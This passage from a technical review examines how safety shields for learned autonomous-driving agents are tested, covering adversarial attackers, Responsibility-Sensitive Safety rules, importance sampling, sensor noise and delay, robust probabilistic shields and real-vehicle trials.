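To find more useful crashes, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that includes the safe-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. RSS defines when a situation is dangerous and how each road user must then respond, such as by braking at or above a minimum rate. The team calculated the share of time steps in which the car failed to respond as required, and counted a collision as a success for the search only if that share exceeded a threshold. When time ran out, the penalty depended on this share and no longer on the distance.

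Each trained attacker made 1,000 attempts to cause a crash. Without the RSS reward, the car had done nothing improper in the most common collisions, such as those where a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the RSS reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the episode. In one collision, measurement errors led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

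A separate change added a reward for failures unlike those the search had already found. With this change, the 25 failures in the two-car test included four in which a car was at fault for coming too close to a pedestrian and six in which one car followed the other too closely.

RSS is used here only to assess the car's behaviour after the event, never to correct an action. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses it in the same way, to pick out the meaningful crashes from a large search. A paper can therefore combine RSS, attackers and a driving agent without testing a shield.

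### What counts as a valid failure

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, wrote an explicit test for whether an induced crash is a "valid failure". They work in highway-env, with an ego vehicle and one attacker on a two-lane road. A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the attacker did one of the following:

- changed lanes towards the ego vehicle without leaving the safe distance
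- braked in front of the ego vehicle when it was already closer than the safe distance
- accelerated in the ego vehicle's lane from behind it

All other collisions are valid. The attacker earns 30 points for a valid failure and loses points for an invalid one. It also earns a small reward for every step it spends closer than the safe distance, so that it learns to approach.

In a second stage, an evolutionary algorithm varies the cars' starting positions, lanes, directions and speeds. The simulator replays the attacker's successful moves, while the ego vehicle still reacts. With the same number of test runs (4,000), the two stages together found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the attacker alone. Humeniuk and colleagues tested two learned controllers, both unshielded, and found about 200 distinct failures for each. A clustering algorithm grouped these into about 12 patterns per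 controller. The ego vehicle often changed lanes into the attacker, failed to brake behind it, or cut in so closely that the attacker hit it from behind.

These are ordinary driving mistakes that a shield should prevent, which would make DYNASTO a good test for one. But its definition of a valid failure favors the attacker. It assumes that the ego vehicle reacts within 0.2 seconds and that both cars brake equally hard, and it adds a 5 m margin. If both drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the safe distance is 10 m. The attacker can cut in 11 m ahead and brake as hard as it can, and the resulting crash still counts as a valid failure. If the tested controllers kept highway-env's default of one decision per second, they could have travelled 25 m before responding.

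Whether the attacker behaved properly in such a crash depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo's (2022) introduction to the rules, gives example values in which the rear car reacts within 0.3 seconds but brakes at only 4 m/s², while the front car may brake at 8 m/s². With those values, the safe distance at 25 m/s is 50 m. An attacker that cuts in 30 m ahead and brakes is therefore reckless by Hasuo's definition, even though DYNASTO's counts its behavior as proper.

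Other researchers ask whether a better driver would have avoided the crash. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) rewinds the simulation from the collision, using human reaction time as a benchmark, and searches for planner settings that would have prevented it. If the search finds any, the crash was avoidable and those settings are a possible repair. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the ego vehicle with the "careful and competent" drivers that regulations describe. This comparison is probably the better standard for the public, who will want to know whether a human would have crashed too.

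Even if every crash is avoidable, the failure rate depends on how the researchers generate the attacks. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two unshielded learned planners behind a braking car. In 82 cases from CommonRoad, changing one constant in the generator raised one planner's failure rate from 14 to 57 percent and the other's from 9 to 28 percent. Nearly all the failures were at-fault collisions with the braking car. A failure rate under attack is therefore useful for comparing agents that face the same attacks, but it means little on its own.

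### Attacks on cars with the shield switched on

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no study in which researchers trained an attacker against a learned driving agent while its shield was active, though three studies come close.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested active shields in traffic that was aggressive but did not try to hit the ego vehicle. The other cars followed the usual formulas for speed and lane changes, with settings drawn from a risky range. For example, they were set to follow the car ahead by 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, compared with SUMO's default of one second. The ego vehicle followed hand-written rules and was monitored by one of two conventional shields. The first applies the RSS safe distance and brakes. The second can also change lanes, and chooses a lane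 by assuming worst-case behavior from the cars there. The team compared both with their own shield, which searches possible futures and intervenes only when the ego vehicle's own driving looks likely to fail.

Each combination drove 15,000 rounds of up to 30 seconds, or about 7,200 km:

| Ego vehicle's driver and conventional shield | Collisions | Collisions with the team's shield |
|---|---|---|
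| Stays in lane, shield brakes | 61 | 54 |
| Stays in lane, shield brakes or changes lanes | 66 | 43 |
| Changes lanes, shield brakes or changes lanes | 106 | 78 |

With the conventional shields, the car crashed about once every 70 to 120 km. Cao and colleagues explain that a car in the next lane could cut in suddenly and then brake hard. The braking was mostly within the RSS shield's assumed limit of 4 m/s², which was also the simulated cars' maximum. The cut-ins were the problem because the shield needs a gap of about 28 m at 27 m/s, while these drivers accepted gaps of 8 to 14 m.

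The test has no run without a shield, so it can't show how many crashes the shields prevented. Cao and colleagues also don't sort the collisions by fault. They say their own shield avoids cars behind the agent, which suggests that some of the 61 collisions were rear-end hits.

The team also estimated collision rates in ordinary traffic by giving less weight to crashes that depended on unusually risky drivers. With the second conventional shield, the driver that changed lanes had crashed more often in the hostile traffic than the one that stayed in lane. But its estimated rate in ordinary traffic was about half as high, at 2.2 collisions per million kilometres against 4.1. These estimates are based on about a hundred crashes or fewer, and the team gives no margin of error.

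*REDriver* (2024) tested a shield that corrects the planned path of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, when Apollo is about to break a traffic law. The scenarios came from LawBreaker, a program that searches for situations in which Apollo reliably breaks traffic laws. The team ran each scenario 100 times with and without the shield. Apollo obeyed the law more often with the shield, but not always. Two of the reported results are 73 and 78 successful runs out of 100. The shield helped little at a T-junction with heavy traffic, partly because Apollo sometimes issued a stop command and the correction didn't take effect.

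LawBreaker developed its attacks against Apollo without the shield. A shield may stop existing attacks but still allow new ones, which only an attacker trained against the shielded car would find.

The third study, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020), used a real car controlled by a conventional planner rather than a learned agent. The car performed a lane-swapping task at about 8 m/s beside a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick. Some of the joystick drivers' dangerous moves were careless, and others were meant to cause a collision.

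Leung and colleagues computed the shield in advance by working backwards from every possible collision. They gave each combination of positions, speeds and directions a safety value, which is positive if the ego vehicle can still escape whatever the other car does and negative if a skilled attacker could force a crash. As the value approaches zero, the shield restricts the ego vehicle to steering and braking that should keep the value from falling further.

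The car avoided collisions in these tests, but the safety value still dropped below zero for a time, which the theory rules out. The team blames a mismatch between the real car and its mathematical model. The calculation was also coarse, with grid points 2.5 m apart along the road, even though it took 70 hours of computing. In some of the faster trials, the car swerved out of its lane to stay safe, so the team added a virtual wall to the later tests.

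Judged only by collisions, these trials would have counted as a success. The safety value shows that, for a moment, the worst possible move by the other driver would have caused a crash. Shield studies could report the same kind of measurement in simulation, where it takes almost no extra work.

### Whether a crash outside the limits counts

If an attacker brakes harder than the shield assumes and the ego vehicle hits it, defenders of formal guarantees reply that the crash does not refute the proof, because the proof never covered that case. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the developers of RSS, offers its guarantees for a world in which "all agents comply with RSS". Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it suddenly. This is physically possible, but so unrealistic that the safety rule leaves it out, and nobody would hold the rear car responsible for the crash. Hasuo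 applies the same reasoning to a crash that another vehicle causes by cutting in recklessly. The first section's example of a surrounded car showed that some such exclusion is unavoidable.

Critics object that real drivers exceed these limits too often for violations to be dismissed as freak events. Corso and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will always follow the RSS rules exactly. The cut-ins in Cao and colleagues' traffic are exaggerated versions of ones most motorists have seen, and the resulting crashes can injure passengers even when the other driver exceeded the limits.

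Hasuo agrees with the critics on the facts, and writes that it is unrealistic to expect RSS to bring about a world without accidents, because human drivers in particular may break the rules. Hasuo still considers the rules useful for deciding who is liable. The defenders are right that a crash outside the stated conditions does not disprove a claim limited to those conditions. But such a crash is a fair objection to a paper that reports "zero collisions" without giving the conditions.

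Researchers could test the defenders' position directly by training attackers against the shielded car in a simulator that holds them to exactly the limits the shield assumes, including those on cut-ins. If the ego vehicle caused even one collision while every assumption held, that would show that the proof or the software is wrong. If many attackers with different starting points and long training all failed to produce such a collision, that would be much stronger evidence for the shield than the same number of scripted episodes, because the attackers would have been trained to produce one.

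The critics' position depends on how often drivers exceed the limits near the shielded car, and how often a crash follows:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \text{violations per km} \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{violation})$$

Suppose another driver breaks one of the shield's assumptions once every 100,000 km. If one violation in ten leads to a crash, the shielded car has one such crash per million km, slightly below the US human rate of one reported crash per 850,000 km. If half of the violations lead to a crash, the shielded car has one such crash per 200,000 km, and the critics' objection is serious.

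Researchers can estimate the first factor from recordings of real traffic. For the second, they could widen the attacker's limits step by step and see when the shielded car starts to crash. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) already describes an attacker whose aggression depends on a single adjustable number. But the attacker's success rate would overstate the risk, because an attacker picks the worst moment to brake or cut in and a careless driver usually doesn't. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by reconstructing real drivers' violations and putting the shielded car in their path.

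## Rare situations, sensor error and unfamiliar places

Testing with an attacker finds crashes quickly, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen on an ordinary road. Importance sampling can estimate that. The experimenter makes dangerous behaviour more common in the test than in real traffic, then counts each crash as a fraction of a crash to correct for the difference. The estimate is only as accurate as the experimenter's figures for how real drivers behave. Most such tests also assume that the car has the exact position of everything around it.

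### Counting each crash as a fraction of a crash

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $I(x)$ is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate over $N$ test episodes is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

In an invented example, a reckless cut-in happens in one in 10,000 episodes on the road. The shielded car crashes in a fifth of these episodes and in no others, so its true crash rate is one in 50,000. The experimenter puts a reckless cut-in into half the test episodes.

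| | Cut-ins as on the road | Cut-ins in half of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected reckless cut-ins | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.04 | 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | Almost always 0 | About 1 in 50,000 |

The first test would most likely record zero collisions again. The second estimates the crash rate to within about 13 percent, a precision that would require about 11 million episodes with ordinary sampling.

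Suppose the experimenter has misjudged how often reckless cut-ins happen, and the real frequency is one episode out of 2,000. Each crash should then have a weight of 0.001, and the true rate is one crash in 10,000 episodes. The test still gives one in 50,000. Running more episodes makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The error is even worse for a situation that the test leaves out, because there are no crashes from it to weight.

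*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes rare-event simulation as an alternative to proving a driving system correct, arguing that nobody can define "correct" well enough. For example, running a red light may be the right decision if an out-of-control truck is about to hit the car from behind, but a shield that always enforced the red light would block it. Rare-event simulation estimates how often a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision in a run, falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

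Crash rates are harder to estimate in longer scenarios because the other drivers make many decisions, and the weights for all of them multiply. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions, each reckless once in 10,000 times on the road but half the time in the test. On the road, an episode with any reckless decision nearly always has exactly one, so these episodes determine the crash rate. In the test, only about 1 percent of episodes have exactly one, and the rest add almost nothing to the estimate. With 30 decisions, only about one test episode in 36 million has exactly one. Errors also multiply, so if the experimenter's figures for ten decisions are each 20 percent off in the same direction, the weight is wrong by a factor of about six.

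### Other cars that misbehave at chosen moments

One way around this is to have the other drivers behave normally most of the time and recklessly only at critical moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to select those moments. The network controls the surrounding cars, which drive as people do in recorded traffic until it selects one to make a dangerous move.

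Training such a network runs into the same problem as testing the car, because almost none of the training data contains anything dangerous. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the mathematics. A neural network learns by estimating, from samples, which way to adjust its settings. Suppose that only a share $\rho$ of the samples is safety-critical and that the others cancel out on average. Dropping the others leaves the average estimate the same and, if the typical size of a sample's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is critical, reduces the variance of the estimate to

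$$\sigma^2_{\text{critical only}} \le \rho\,\sigma^2_{\text{all}}.$$

If one sample in a million is critical, the variance shrinks at least a millionfold. The critical samples have to include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn from cases where the car avoided a crash.

In one demonstration, Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3 percent of all time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data learned nothing useful. For the main test, they simulated a car on 400 m of two-lane highway:

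| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million episodes | 1 in 312 episodes |
| Episodes needed to estimate the rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, but the ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes, too few to rule out a difference of a quarter. The method still needed far less testing, and the reduction was about as large at a simulated German roundabout.

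More crashes don't always make a better test. In one version, the network learned from the traffic it was producing. The number of crashes rose steadily during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed method of choosing dangerous moves.

They call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as a test in their ordinary simulated traffic. They built that traffic from driving data and take it to represent the real world. Liu and Feng are more cautious about this step, and warn that errors in modelling behaviour make the simulation differ from reality. Dangerous behaviour may have a probability of around one in a million. If the modelled probability is one in a million and the true one is three in a million, the absolute error is tiny, but the true crash rate that depends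 on it is three times the estimate.

Follow-up work has concentrated on finding the critical moments. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that existing predictors tend to either raise too many alarms or miss dangerous events. They train their own predictor in stages, on data with a growing share of such events. Missed events matter here because the training would discard them as harmless. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments.

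### Why a worst-case safeguard crashed 66 times

Cao, Xu and colleagues used importance sampling in their 2020 test of safeguards in aggressive highway traffic. With the same hand-written driver, the car had 66 collisions in 7,194 km under a conventional "reachable set" safeguard and 43 in 7,217 km under their adaptive one. The collisions under the conventional safeguard are surprising, since it is designed to account for the worst that other cars could do.

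But its worst case leaves out the sudden cut-ins described earlier. It covers only how hard the cars ahead might brake and whether a car behind in the next lane might catch up. Suppose the ego vehicle and a neighbour are both travelling at 27 m/s when the neighbour cuts in 10 m ahead and brakes at 4 m/s². The safeguard decides every 0.75 seconds, so the ego vehicle may start braking 0.75 seconds after the neighbour, also at 4 m/s². By then the gap has shrunk by 1.1 m and is closing at 3 m/s. If both keep braking, they collide about 3.7 seconds after the neighbour started.

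Cao and colleagues explain that worst-case assumptions made the reachable-set safeguard give up lane changes that might have avoided some of these crashes. It made the equivalent of six full lane changes in 15,000 rounds, and 687 hard brakes. The adaptive safeguard made about 340 lane changes and 28 hard brakes. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that allowing for everything the surrounding vehicles can physically do may leave no safe action. The complete shields described earlier keep a verified fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve for this situation, but the reachable-set safeguard doesn't have one.

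The adaptive safeguard, which searches up to nine seconds ahead, estimates each driver's settings in IDM and MOBIL, the same two formulas that control the simulated traffic. It wouldn't have this advantage on the road, because real drivers don't follow either formula.

The paper gives one collision rate as 8.2 per 1,000 km, but 66 collisions in 7,194 km are 9.2 per 1,000 km. The rates for the other five combinations of driver and safeguard are correct, including the adaptive safeguard's 6.0. The paper's stated improvement of 34.8 percent also fits 66 collisions, so the mistake is probably in the rate, not the count. If the two safeguards were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

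After weighting, the estimates for ordinary traffic are 4.1 collisions per million km with the reachable-set safeguard and 2.4 with the adaptive one. The average crash with the reachable-set safeguard therefore counts as about 1/2,200 of a crash. These estimates probably omit some crashes. The paper's description suggests that the test drew only from the risky range of driver settings. If so, it included no driver who keeps a one-second gap or makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², and weighting cannot add the crashes that such drivers would cause.

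### Exact positions and nothing hidden

Importance sampling varies what the other cars do, but the ego vehicle may still perceive them without error. SUMO and highway-env store every car's exact position and speed, and experimenters commonly pass these directly to the agent and the shield. An agent that receives every position from a drone dataset, such as highD or inD, has an overhead view of the road that real cars lack.

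The difference matters most where something blocks the view. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a parked van at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. If the shield needs 0.4 seconds to respond and the car then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. The shield could avoid this only by assuming that someone may be standing behind the van. The car would then have to slow to 35 km/h beside every parked van so that it could stop within the visible 10 m. A shield that makes predictions only for road users it has detected lets the car drive faster and would record no collisions in any test without hidden pedestrians.

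Information can also arrive late. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields for a car whose observations are up to 1.5 seconds old. The shield computes every position the other car could have reached since the last observation and allows only actions that are safe for all of them. Cano Córdoba tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with more detailed vehicle physics than SUMO, using CARLA's standard driver modified to be more reckless. Two cars approached a junction without signals. The shield prevented every collision, but the thesis doesn't give the number of runs. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier. In a separate grid game, where a shielded robot collected treasure while avoiding a child, a three-step delay lowered the robot's score from 50 to 30.

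The junction shield divides positions and speeds into coarse steps, so it sometimes reached states for which it had no safe action. None of these cases led to a collision. As with the real car that Leung and colleagues tested, a collision count alone would not have shown that the guarantee no longer held.

### ShieldNN and the car's own behaviour

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) also used CARLA but tested a different condition of the proof, the vehicle model. The proof treats the car as a bicycle, while CARLA simulates a four-wheeled vehicle. The shield still receives exact positions, which the team converts into the distance and angle that a laser scanner would report.

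The shield corrects only the steering, to keep the car a minimum distance from a stationary obstacle:

$$r_{\min}(\xi) = \frac{\bar r}{\sigma\cos(\xi/2)+1-\sigma}$$

Here $\xi$ is the car's direction relative to the obstacle, $\bar r$ is the basic safety distance of 4 m, and $\sigma$ is a parameter set to 0.48. The required distance is 4 m when the car points straight away from the obstacle and 7.7 m when it points straight at it. The proof shows that a car that moves exactly as the bicycle model predicts never gets closer than the required distance if it starts at least that far away.

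The obstacles were pedestrians who stood still on a curved road. Ferlez and colleagues trained three agents and tested each for 200 episodes with and without the shield, then repeated the test after shifting the pedestrians at random. The table gives the share of episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian.

| How the agent trained | No shield | Shield | Shifted pedestrians, no shield | Shifted pedestrians, shield |
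|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pedestrians | 99.5% | 0.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| With pedestrians, no shield | 8.5% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| With pedestrians and shield | 44% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

A rate of 0.5 percent is one episode in 200. The third agent also had three collisions while training with the shield on. The paper gives the length of that training as 6,000 episodes in one place and 60,000 in another, so the rate could be one in 2,000 or one in 20,000. Ferlez and colleagues believe that the difference between the bicycle model and the simulated car caused all these collisions. If so, a test can't find such failures when its simulator moves the car by the same equations as the proof.

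The shield helped the agent avoid obstacles but also made it hit the kerb more often, because steering away from a person sends the car towards the edge of the road. By the end of training, the agent with the shield was hitting the kerb in 30 percent of episodes, compared with 8 percent for the agent that had trained among pedestrians without it. Kerb hits ended an episode, but the team didn't count them as unsafe because the shield wasn't designed to prevent them.

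Some tasks in CARLA are easy, even though the simulator is realistic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zoon (2021) reported zero collisions for two shields in CARLA, both during and after training. In one scenario the agent had to learn to drive straight, and in the other it had to avoid hitting vehicles on a straight road.

### Pedestrians in a car park

Cano Córdoba's thesis also describes a probabilistic shield for a self-parking car. An agent trained by reinforcement learning follows a planned path while pedestrians walk around. To model the car, Cano Córdoba ran a detailed simulation of a real vehicle many times and recorded how its speed changed. The shield's grid uses steps of 2 m for position and 2 m/s for speed, and the randomness in its model accounts for some of the rounding error.

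The pedestrian model is cruder. At each step, a pedestrian moves in a random direction, independent of the previous step. The model makes children the most erratic and elderly people the least. The car has a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian it detects, and it may take only actions that every shield allows. In theory, one shield could require the car to brake and another require it to accelerate, leaving it no permitted action, but this never happened in the tests.

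The shield allows an action if the chance of avoiding a collision over a set number of steps is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best chance available:

$$P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{action}) \ge \lambda \cdot P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{best action})$$

With a single pedestrian, the shield always allows at least one action, but it doesn't cap the absolute risk of a collision. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the best action has only a 60 percent chance of avoiding the pedestrian, the shield still accepts an action with a 57 percent chance.

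The test compared the shield with a conventional automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds, for a total of less than seven minutes of driving per system. Cano Córdoba says the scenarios were designed to end in a collision unless a safety system stepped in, but the results don't include a collision count. Even if a system avoided a collision in all 20 scenarios, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 14 percent.

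The thesis does give evidence about comfort. With the shield alone, the average jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) was 0.65 m/s³, against 1.00 with the emergency brake alone. When both were on, the emergency brake was active 8 percent of the time instead of 19 percent. The average distance to pedestrians was about 4 m in every case, but an average is weak evidence about the closest approach.

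### Noisy sensors and a second dataset

Better evidence on noise and unfamiliar traffic comes from safe learning without a hard shield. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) gave their agents a prediction of how soon they were likely to crash or leave the road. Nothing blocked a dangerous action, so the agents could use the prediction or ignore it. They drove among simulated cars that reacted to them, in scenes from two public datasets, Waymo's and nuPlan's Boston recordings.

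Keswani and Bhattacharyya measure safety with a cost that rises by 2 points whenever the car collides or leaves the road. For one learning method, CPO, the average cost without predictions was about 2 per scenario with clean sensor data and rose above 10 when they added even fairly low random noise to the distance readings. With predictions, it stayed below 3 at every noise level they tested, with 500 scenarios per level. The noise was independent random error, which is easier to cope with than a sensor that misses a pedestrian entirely. Keswani and Bhattacharyya note that more realistic faults remain to be tested.

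They also tested each agent on the dataset it hadn't trained on, using 1,000 scenarios each time. The table shows two of the five learning methods, both with predictions.

| Method and test data | Trained on the same data: cost, goal reached | Trained on the other data: cost, goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| P3O, Waymo scenes | 1.25, 93% | 2.68, 92% |
| CPO, Waymo scenes | 1.52, 82% | 2.63, 72% |
| P3O, nuPlan scenes | 2.75, 85% | 1.79, 56% |
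| CPO, nuPlan scenes | 1.33, 78% | 0.86, 83% |

In the first row, the agent trained elsewhere reached its goal almost as often as the one trained locally but had more than twice the cost, a difference the goal-reaching rate didn't show. In the last row, the agent trained on Waymo's data did better on nuPlan than the agent trained on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the busier and more varied Waymo scenes are better preparation. The predictions didn't always help. With another method, TRPOPID, they raised the cost from 2.95 to 5.43 when the agent was trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo scenes.

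A set-based shield doesn't learn from traffic, so its proof applies in a new city as long as its assumptions hold there. The agent behind it might propose more bad actions in the new city, and the shield would have to overrule it more often. This would probably lead to unfinished journeys before it led to collisions, as it did at the Neuköllner Strasse junction in Aachen. In ShieldNN's one test in a new place, the agents hit no obstacles and completed at least 97 percent of the track, but they had first been trained there for an extra 500 episodes.

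### Shields that allow for a wrong model

A probabilistic shield depends on traffic data because it needs a probability for each event. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range of values that fit the observations of what happens after each action in each state. The shield must keep the risk below the limit even if an adversary picks the worst values in every range.

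The limit covers the whole run. The shield starts with a budget, which is the total probability of failure it may allow, and every risky action uses some of it. In the earlier four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent with a 10 percent budget could take the 10 percent risk only once and would have to choose the harmless action at every later step.

With a stated confidence, 95 percent in the experiments, all the true probabilities lie within their ranges. If they do, the shield guarantees that the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most the chosen limit, whatever the agent learns. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the shield allows everything that would be safe for every model within the ranges.

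Narrowing the probability ranges takes a lot of data. Suppose the model has 10,000 possible transitions between states and all the ranges must hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence. If an event never occurs in 1,000 observations of an action, the shield must still allow for a probability of up to 1.3 percent. After 20,000 observations, that falls to 0.06 percent, but a car that takes several such decisions every second would still exceed a small limit on total risk almost at once. No amount of data proves that an unseen event is impossible, so the researchers have to know in advance which events can occur, or assume a minimum probability for any that do.

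The team tested shields on media streaming, a grid world and *Pac-Man*, running 15 evaluation episodes at a time. They used between 10 and 20,000 observations for each action in each state. With too few observations, they couldn't always construct a shield, and agents earned less reward with the shields they could construct. Agents often earned more with shields based on single best estimates, but those shields frequently missed the safety target when data was scarce.

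Driving would need far more data. Cano Córdoba's simple junction, with two cars and no steering, has about 1.1 million combinations of positions and speeds, with three actions in each. Observing each action 20,000 times in every combination would take 69 billion half-second steps, or about 1,100 years of driving. Sharing data between similar states could greatly reduce the total, but it requires further assumptions. The ranges also cover only the uncertainty from a limited sample. If the observations come from a simulator with unrealistically polite drivers, the true probabilities may lie outside them.

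### Tests with real vehicles

A test on a physical car includes real brakes, tyres and delays, so nobody has to model them. Cano Córdoba notes that most work on shielded driving has been tested in simulation, with some recent tests on small-scale prototypes. Kochdumper and colleagues, for example, used a model racing car. Leung and colleagues tested a full-sized shielded car, but a conventional planner drove it.

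Feng and colleagues used their trained traffic to test a full-sized car, a Lincoln MKZ driven by the open-source driving software Autoware rather than a shielded learning agent. The car drove on a 4 km highway track and an urban test track in Michigan. The surrounding cars existed only in SUMO, which received the real car's movements and sent back those of the simulated cars.

Real-car tests of this size can't establish a crash rate directly. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a car would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about 640,000 trips along the 4 km track, to show that it has no more reported crashes than human drivers. Weighted crashes with virtual cars could greatly reduce that distance. A shielded agent could drive in the same set-up, and a virtual car could cut in 10 m ahead of it without endangering anyone. The test would then include the real car's braking and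 steering, but not errors in detecting traffic, because there would be no other car for its cameras to detect.
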